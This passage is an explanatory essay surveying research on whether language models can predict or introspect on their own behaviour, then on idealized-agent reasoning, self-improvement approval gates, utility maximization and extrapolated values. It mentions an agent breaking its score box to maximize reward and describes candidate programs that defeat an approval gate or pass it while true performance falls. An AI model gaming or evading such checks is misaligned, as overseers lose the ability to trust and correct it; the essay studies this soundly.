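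Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict themselves and, separately, each other, using 23,944 examples in each case. Training helped considerably, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Neither approach clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversation. Li and colleagues had found privileged access in the same two models on the narrower question of whether removing a hint from the prompt would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues cannot fully explain the difference, but they suggest that the effect may be fragile or may need more training data to appear on a broader task.

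When models predict their own broad tendencies, such as giving in to pressure or breaking rules, they seem to rely on general knowledge about AI systems. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would show a given behaviour in different situations, then compared the answers with measured rates. They used nine evaluations and models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A correlation of 1 between predicted and measured rates would mean that a model's predictions rose and fell exactly in line with its behaviour, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were no help in telling which situations made the behaviour more common.

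| What the models answered | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| How often would you do this? (from a description) | 0.04 |
| The same, with the model's own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| How often would a capable AI agent do this? (with the exact test questions) | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves (with the exact test questions) | 0.35 |

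Removing the model from the question therefore did not lower the scores. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to about 97% of the variation that the researchers could reliably measure was specific to each model, so the low scores do not simply reflect a lack of differences between models. The frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at picking out their own tendencies.

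The one effect of using the word "you" was that models gave rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject when asked how often it would drop a correct answer if a user objected.

### Planting a concept in a model

Another approach is to change a model's internal state and test whether the model reports the change. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for prompts about other words, leaving a pattern that roughly represents dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to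 its activations while it answered.

When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named it about 20% of the time. A report counted only if it came before the model mentioned the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. Someone who read only the prompt could not have named the concept, because the prompt did not contain it. This makes the result better evidence of privileged access than a correct statement about the model's general habits.

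Most trials failed. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. Stronger injections produced garbled text.

Later work suggests that models detect that something is unusual more often than they identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a smaller Qwen model reported 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3% of them.

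Some of the reports may come from a tendency to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald found that, for injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection when asked about a different model as when asked about itself. Even at a setting where this problem was small, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so they conclude that part of the effect is real.

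Singh and colleagues tested whether models could tell an injection into their activations from a strange prompt. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. Even when the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. The researchers conclude that the models may be reacting to anything out of the ordinary. They define introspection more strictly than privileged access, requiring the model to represent its own state and not just respond to it.

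*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) rejects the contrast between introspection and detecting anomalies. It counts detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on that change through an internal route and does not merely translate the change into words. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. A model may have information about its state that an outsider lacks and still be unable to report what is wrong or where it came from.

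A model's ability to report its internal states is less significant when the information is easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. They also trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance (one in nine). By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The classifier scored 37.2% even on a network with random, untrained weights. A disturbance this large leaves an obvious trace, so a model that can report it may still be unable to report the reasons for an ordinary answer.

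Models have done poorly on tests of subtler internal states once researchers removed the clues in the text. Earlier studies had asked models to predict labels computed from their own activations, but Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the input did equally well. Aoki and colleagues made a model repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on its activations, with no explanation of how to raise the score. Because the sentence never changed, the model could improve its score only by changing its internal state. Four models showed no consistent ability to do this.

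### Foreseeing refusals and failures

Developers may care more about whether a self-prediction is correct than about where it comes from. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested four models on 300 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, with different wordings of each. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence, then received the request in a new conversation. Gondil reports 3,754 trials in all, although four models with 900 trials each would make 3,600. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with requests grouped by how often the model refused them.

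| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | 20–40% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

The lower scores in the 20–40% and 60–80% columns do not necessarily show poor self-knowledge. If a model refuses a request 70% of the time, always predicting a refusal will be right 70% of the time, and doing better requires knowing which wordings or random choices lead to a refusal. Most of the scores in these columns are between 60% and 80%, about what perfect knowledge of the refusal rates would give.

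Llama's predictions separated refusals from other responses better than GPT-5.2's did, but Llama predicted refusal far too often and went on to answer many of the requests it had expected to refuse. Even when it gave its highest confidence rating, it was right only 76.3% of the time, compared with 98.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These results show accurate prediction but do not establish privileged access, because Gondil did not ask another model to make the same predictions. Anyone familiar with chatbots could guess many of the answers. The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, and counting only complete ones lowers GPT-5.2's accuracy to 56.8%.

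Models are worse at predicting whether they will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, finds that every model tested was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. On multi-step tasks, several frontier models became more overconfident as they went along. Models that reason before answering were no better than the others.

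The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their estimates, so the bad decisions came from overconfident estimates. Suppose a task pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. If a model estimates its chance of success at 70%, the expected gain is 40 cents, so it accepts. If its real chance is 40%, it loses 20 cents on average. Some models became less overconfident after they saw examples of their own failures, and so made much better decisions.

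### Are any of these failures logical limits?

The diagonal argument does not explain any of the failures above, because it requires behaviour that reacts to the prediction. Researchers testing self-prediction generally asked for the prediction in one conversation and measured the behaviour in another, so the prediction could not affect the behaviour. The failures also do not involve an uncomputable question, because a model answering a short prompt does a limited amount of calculation, and anyone can find out its answer by running it.

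Better training can remove some of the errors. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The preferences were random, so the model could not guess them from common sense, and it was trained only to make the choices, not to describe the preferences. Early in training, its choices already followed the preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of the preferences barely matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

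By then the model stored the preferences in earlier layers, which Atkinson and colleagues think made them available to the parts of the network that put information into words. A smaller model that could not describe its choices accurately did much better when the researchers trained only its early layers. So the poor descriptions came from where the information was stored, not from a theoretical limit. Llama's excessive predictions of refusal and the models' overconfidence also look like errors that training could reduce. Earlier work cited in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that models can learn to detect injected patterns with high accuracy and no false alarms on trials without an injection.

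Other errors would remain after any amount of training. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter is "a" in 70% of its answers, and no method that ignores the random draws can predict that letter correctly more than 70% of the time. The model can still give the correct probability. Predicting the name of the main character in an unwritten story is hard for a different reason. The model has to answer at once, but writing the story takes a long calculation. If it could write the story first, it could read off the name, though random word choices might lead to a different story next time.

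Training on self-prediction comes closer to the case where the answer depends on the prediction, because it can change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict. Suppose a model trained to report a refusal rate of p ends up with an actual rate of 0.2 + 0.5p. If it originally refuses 30% of requests and learns to report this, it will then refuse 35%. Training it to report 35% raises the actual rate to 37.5%, and further rounds bring both numbers towards 40%, the fixed point where they match. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuned models partly describe the models they were before fine-tuning. But this effect does not explain most of the errors, because predictions were no more accurate when Karvonen and colleagues kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged during training.

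Asking a model Wolpert's question, "Is your answer no?", is an easy way to produce a true logical limit on purpose. No training could help the model answer correctly, and its failure would not be evidence of how well it knows itself.

Milder cases may occur in ordinary use. Gondil points out that real conversations have a history, while those in the experiment started fresh. If a model writes that it will refuse a request and then receives that request in the same conversation, its prediction is part of the text it reads and may make it more likely to refuse. The prediction would then be partly self-fulfilling, and a high score would overstate how well the model predicts its behaviour. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing how often the model refuses with and without its prediction in the conversation.

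## When does reasoning from an unbounded agent mislead about a real one?

Most of the errors that language models make about themselves come from their training, from random word choices or from having to answer immediately. A model of an unbounded agent leaves out these causes. Anyone who uses such a model to think about real AI systems needs a way to tell which of its conclusions apply to them.

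### The case for starting with unlimited computing

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that someone who cannot formally state what the best decision would be is probably not ready to design a system that looks for good decisions in practice. They don't think testing alone can give enough confidence in a very capable system, because the system may meet situations nobody thought to test. In 2002, for example, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program to evolve an electronic circuit that oscillates. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation without radio waves would have missed this solution.

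The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks how we would program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get high scores from an indestructible box, brute force would work. Like AIXI, the computer could treat programs as hypotheses about the box and take the actions they predicted would score best. But nothing in the world outputs a score for diamond. The computer would have to look for carbon atoms inside its hypotheses, and still recognize them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. MIRI did not know how to write that program, even for an arbitrarily fast computer.

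If the box in this example can be broken, the agent's best plan may be to open it and make it output the highest score forever. Finding that plan doesn't take unlimited computing, so the danger applies to real systems too.

An online essay called *unbounded analysis* defends reasoning from unbounded agents but warns that it can remove the hard part of a problem. An agent that can simulate its successor exactly has no trouble trusting it, but the original problem was how to trust a successor too capable to simulate. A theorist can also represent the hard part with a symbol and give no method for computing it. For example, an agent that might damage its own hardware could add a term to its calculations for "the expected utility of all such damage". According to the essay, one warning sign is that a paper was very easy to write.

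### What unlimited computing can hide

Some ideal solutions teach us little about practical ones. With unlimited computing power, we could sort a list of names by trying every order until one was alphabetical. Twenty names have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, but standard methods sort them with fewer than 100 comparisons and don't resemble that search. Shannon's ideal chess player was more helpful because practical chess programs also search ahead.

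Reasoning from an unbounded agent is more misleading when the conclusion depends on power that a real system lacks. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) imagine a safe that contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and has a combination of 40 binary digits. They ask how much someone should pay to learn the first 20 digits.

An agent with unlimited time should pay nothing for the digits, because it can try all 2^40 combinations. The standard way of valuing information also gives 0, since the digits don't make any particular secret more likely. But suppose an agent has time for only 2^20 attempts, about a million. Without the digits, it has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, which is worth about 95 cents. With the first 20 digits, it is certain to succeed, so they are worth almost the whole $1,000,000.

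### Weakening the premise

We can test a conclusion drawn from an ideal agent by finding the premise that assumes the agent is ideal, weakening it slightly, and checking whether the conclusion weakens slightly or fails.

One example is a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, in which a person and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can predict the person perfectly. The person, knowing this, writes 9, and the agent's best response is to write 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse.

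The agent can be at a disadvantage even if it predicts imperfectly. Suppose it predicts the person's number correctly with probability q. When it does, it writes whatever number brings the total to 10, and otherwise it writes 5. Writing 9 then earns the person 9q dollars on average, while writing 5 always earns $5, so writing 9 is better for the person whenever q is above 5/9, or about 56%.

I. J. Good's theorem about information shows that we also need to measure how much an agent loses when the conclusion fails. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that the proof assumes the agent is certain it will update by conditionalization.

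Suppose Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. The first toss tells her nothing about the second, so a perfect reasoner could look at it without harm. But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that, if she looks, she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% sure that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then take a bet with an expected value of 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50, so looking at the first toss costs her ε/2 dollars on average.

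Any doubt at all makes it better for Ann not to look, but if ε is 1%, she loses only half a cent by following Good's advice and looking. In Neth's other example, the coin has an unknown bias, so the first toss is useful. If Ann looks, she gains 33 cents on average if she updates correctly and loses $2 if she overreacts, so she should look unless the chance of overreacting is above 1/7.

A conclusion may survive a slight weakening of its premise and still be badly wrong about a real agent. Suppose an agent can try 99% of the combinations of the safe. The first 20 digits are then worth $10,000 to it, so calling them worthless is only slightly wrong. As the share it can try falls, their value rises steadily towards $1,000,000. We therefore have to ask how far the real system is from the ideal, as well as weaken the premise.

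### When calculation costs something

Suppose someone offers Ann $10 for correctly saying whether 2^67 − 1 is prime. If she thinks the chances are even, a guess is worth $5. Calculating the answer is worth $10 minus the cost of the calculation, so she should calculate if that cost is below $5 and guess if it is higher.

An agent that calculates for free should always calculate. If calculating costs Ann 10 cents, she should calculate too, and she ends up only 10 cents worse off than the ideal agent. The advice to always calculate fails once the cost reaches half the prize, or $5. It would have failed in 1876, when Lucas's test took far more than $5 worth of work by hand.

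Halpern and Pass build the cost of computation into decision theory. Their agent chooses a program instead of an act, and its utility depends on both the program's output and the cost of running it. The agent may be unsure how long a program will run or whether its answer will be right, so the theory has to allow impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime.

When reading evidence takes effort, some habits that seem irrational become good policies. Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to early evidence and sometimes ignore what comes later. Suppose Ann has to guess the answer to a yes-or-no question from a series of independent reports, each of which is right 80% of the time. She decides in advance how many to read and goes with the majority. She will be right 89.6% of the time with three reports, 94.2% with five, and 96.7% with seven. If a correct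 guess pays $1 and each report costs 2 cents to read, going from three reports to five costs 4 cents and gains her 4.6 cents on average. Going from five to seven also costs 4 cents but gains only 2.5 cents, so she should ignore everything after the fifth report. Two people with different initial opinions may stop at different points and reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

Halpern and Pass's agent is still unbounded in one respect. A program's utility can be reduced to reflect how hard the program is to find, but the agent compares the expected utilities of all its programs without using any computation. A real agent would need computation even to decide whether to calculate, so at some point it has to rely on habit or training.

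Developers of language models face the same choice when they decide how long a model should reason. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) values an answer at 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, minus a penalty for each token, which is a word or part of a word. This is Ann's problem, except that the calculation is less reliable, and more of it sometimes makes the answer worse. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), accuracy on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while hard problems benefited from up to about 8,000. Beyond 12,000 tokens, further reasoning lowered accuracy overall, so it would not have been worthwhile even without a penalty. The researchers made the models continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop early, which may have caused some of the harm.

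An unbounded agent also never has to choose which problem to think about. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for each exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth, but this had almost no effect on how much they worked on it. The correlation between points and effort was 0.00 on the shortest exams and only 0.11 on the longest. The models mostly took the questions in the order given. On the 20-question exams, the five models that ran locally did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but still didn't favour the valuable questions.

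### Can a program approve only real improvements?

An AI system that improves itself needs a way to decide which changes to accept. Developers often use an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or a model trained to score the results. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else.

In the proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that scores no better than the current program or rejects one that scores higher.

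Allowing the gate to make random errors does not help. If it gave the wrong verdict on each candidate at most a third of the time, another program could work out its verdict for every possible series of coin tosses and take the more common one, which would make a perfect gate. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but it still exists. Moser and colleagues also rule out a program that only has to find one improvement in any list that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list.

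A gate can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A more useful gate would accept a change only with a proof that it is an improvement. If the proof system is sound, this gate never approves a change that isn't an improvement, but it misses infinitely many that are.

The theorem no longer holds if we set a time limit. Suppose the score counts only what a program outputs within T steps, and the system can make only a fixed number of proposals, each within its own time limit. The gate can then run each candidate for T steps and choose one that scores higher than the current program. A candidate that ran this gate inside itself would not finish in time, because the gate takes more than T steps. This works for any fixed T, even 10^100.

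The conclusion only partly fails the test. Any limit makes the impossible gate possible, but that gate has to run for longer than the programs it judges. Suppose a gate has one hour to decide, and we care about what programs do over a day. A candidate program could spend its first hours running the gate on itself and then do the opposite of what the gate approved, so no one-hour gate can be right about every program that runs for a day. The weaker conclusion, that no gate much quicker than the programs it judges can be right about all of them, does apply to real systems.

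Both versions are about the worst case, so they do not rule out a gate that is right about nearly all the changes an actual system proposes. They also do not cover a gate that consults a person, although a person can make mistakes too.

Moser and colleagues found another problem that arises even with a time limit and when no candidate reacts to the gate. Suppose there are six tasks, and the gate counts only the ones a program solves within the limit. With each update, the program gets faster at one task it used to solve slowly and stops solving another.

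| Version | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Failed | Score within the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because the score measured within the limit rises, while the true score falls from 6 to 3. This result assumes only that the gate stops measuring before the slow answers arrive, so it does not depend on unlimited computing power. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically rechecking the system with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss. They constructed this chain to show that such a decline is possible, so it is not evidence of how often real updates cause one.

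### Will an advanced AI act as a consistent maximizer?

Many arguments about AI risk assume that an advanced AI will choose as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008, and Yudkowsky has defended similar views. The best-known argument for it is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay $1 for each swap it prefers. If it starts with the cherry, a trader can sell it the banana, then the apple, then the cherry again, leaving it $3 poorer. A capable agent would presumably notice such losses and change its preferences.

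The argument is meant to lead to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. An agent whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if it maximizes expected utility:

- Completeness: it prefers one of any two options or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
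- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that avoiding sure losses does not require all of these. Suppose an agent prefers a job in Paris with an extra $1,000 in salary to the same job without it, but cannot compare either with a job in Rome. It might swap the higher-paid Paris job for the Rome job, then swap the Rome job for the lower-paid Paris job, losing $1,000 for nothing. If it never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down, the trader can't exploit it in this way, even though its preferences are still incomplete.

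The argument doesn't show that the agent had a utility function to begin with, even if, as a defender can reply, the rule gradually fills in the agent's missing preferences. After the agent gives up the better Paris job for Rome, it will always refuse the worse Paris job, as if it preferred Rome. But the preference it ends up acting on depends on which offer came first.

The argument relies on the ideal when it assumes that an agent finds and repairs every inconsistency at no cost. If outcomes differ in 300 yes-or-no features, there are 2^300 of them, and no real agent can check every set of three outcomes for a cycle in its preferences. If finding and repairing a particular cycle costs $50 of computing, and the agent expects to lose $3 to it, the agent should leave the cycle alone. This weakens the conclusion. We should expect a capable agent to be consistent about choices that it makes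 often or that matter a great deal, and less consistent about others.

Even if an AI were perfectly consistent, we could predict little about its behaviour from that alone. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the exact history in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to every other history. To predict that an AI will gather money or resist shutdown, we need a further premise about what it values.

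### What language models choose

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a single utility function fairly well, and that larger models were more consistent. Developers had not intended some of the resulting values, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also finds that models mostly satisfy the conditions of utility theory. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models.

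Whether a model counts as having a ranking depends on how much error we allow. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards to test whether models rank seven moral principles. One requires the model to choose in line with a fixed ranking at least half the time for every pair of principles, and the other requires at least 90%.

The pattern of errors also matters. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking plus independent random noise, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time, because A and C are further apart than either of the other pairs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports that seven open-weight models broke this rule too often for chance to explain. The models compared jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives and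 people in a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. If it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. They found the equivalent of almost five rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about the car. But for eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, they found only one ranking, so those violations need another explanation.

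These findings are compatible with high transitivity scores. A model that chose A over C 65% of the time in the example above would break the rule about frequencies, but its most common choices would still form a ranking.

Forcing a model to choose between options doesn't show whether it can compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the data that developers collect from people to train AI systems. Someone who has to choose between options they can't compare may look irrational even if they aren't.

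Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted a utility function to the choices of each of seven models, for example about saving the lives of people from different countries. The functions correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome had been promised.

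| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high instead of one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to try hard | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class…" instead of "You are a skilled…" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The promise of a preferred outcome made no clear difference to the quality of the models' work, although other changes to the prompt could make it better or worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. This is a problem for the step from "has a utility function" to "will pursue it", at least for these models. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable systems of 2026, and models trained to pursue long-term goals might behave differently.

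### What people would want if they knew everything

Soares and Fallenstein consider what to do if AI becomes very capable before anyone has worked out an ideal theory of decisions. One possibility is to have the AI work out which theory people would have wanted with more time. In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed something similar for human values in general, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Under this proposal, a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, wherever their wishes would agree.

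The idea works well in a simple case. Suppose you want a diamond and choose box A because you think it holds the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. There is a clear sense in which you want box B, and a helpful AI would give it to you.

Philosophers had already developed full-information accounts of what is good for a person. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and reasoned without error. Railton gives the example of a dehydrated traveller who craves milk, which would make him feel worse. If he understood his condition, he would want himself to want clear fluids instead.

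David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) objected that no single viewpoint could contain all the information needed to compare whole lives. Sobel argued that the ideal adviser may have to experience a life to know what it is like. If the adviser lives one possible life after another, memories of the earlier ones will change how it experiences the later ones. Someone who remembers a hundred other lives cannot know what it is like to spend a life in a closed religious community and know nothing else. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but someone who suddenly remembered them all might not weigh them fairly. Sobel also worried that a perfect adviser might find our lives so limited that it would prefer us dead, as some people would rather die than live with severe brain damage.

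Rosati objects that a person's character affects how they see a life. A cautious person and a reckless one may each be unable to appreciate what the other finds in the same life. An adviser able to appreciate every life would need conflicting traits, or would have changed so much from the original person that this person might have no reason to take its advice.

If Sobel and Rosati are right, the ideal is contradictory, so more intelligence would not help an AI carry it out. One reply is that a nonhuman adviser might understand a life without living it, as a good novelist partly can, and keep each memory from affecting the others. Sobel and Rosati can answer that this reply assumes someone could compare the lives from no particular point of view, which they deny.

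Another reply is to replace the single adviser with many, each of whom knows one life well. The advisers could bargain or vote, as in the parliament of moral theories that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed for people who are unsure which theory is right. But if three advisers had the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the result would depend on the voting procedure.

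Yudkowsky's proposal partly allows for this. He used "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable, and wanted the AI to act only where wishes converge. That avoids inventing an answer where there is none, but it may leave the AI with little to act on, and nobody knows how much people's wishes would converge.

The test separates the easy cases from the hard ones. The idealized premise is that the adviser knows everything. For the diamond and the milk, we can weaken this premise a great deal, because the adviser needs only one extra fact. Choosing a way of life is harder. Suppose someone who tries city life first comes to find the country dull, but would have come to find the city unbearable if they had tried the country first. Two advisers who know almost everything could then give opposite advice because they learned the facts in a different order, and learning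 the last few facts might not make them agree.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had tended to favour this kind of view, argued in a 2021 essay that there are many ways to idealize a person, which may lead to different values. Asking one's idealized self which way is right is circular, because one has to choose an idealized self first. He also thought the view made people too passive, as if they only had to discover what another version of themselves would say. Carlsmith still accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, as in the case of the diamond. Beyond that, he thinks they can choose to trust the judgment of various hypothetical selves, but must decide for themselves how far to trust them.

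Anyone who builds an AI to follow extrapolated values would therefore have to choose how it extrapolates them. Soares and Fallenstein see a similar difficulty in letting an AI work out which decision theory people would have wanted. Its makers would first have to trust it to make that decision well, and current decision theory may not be enough to justify even that trust.
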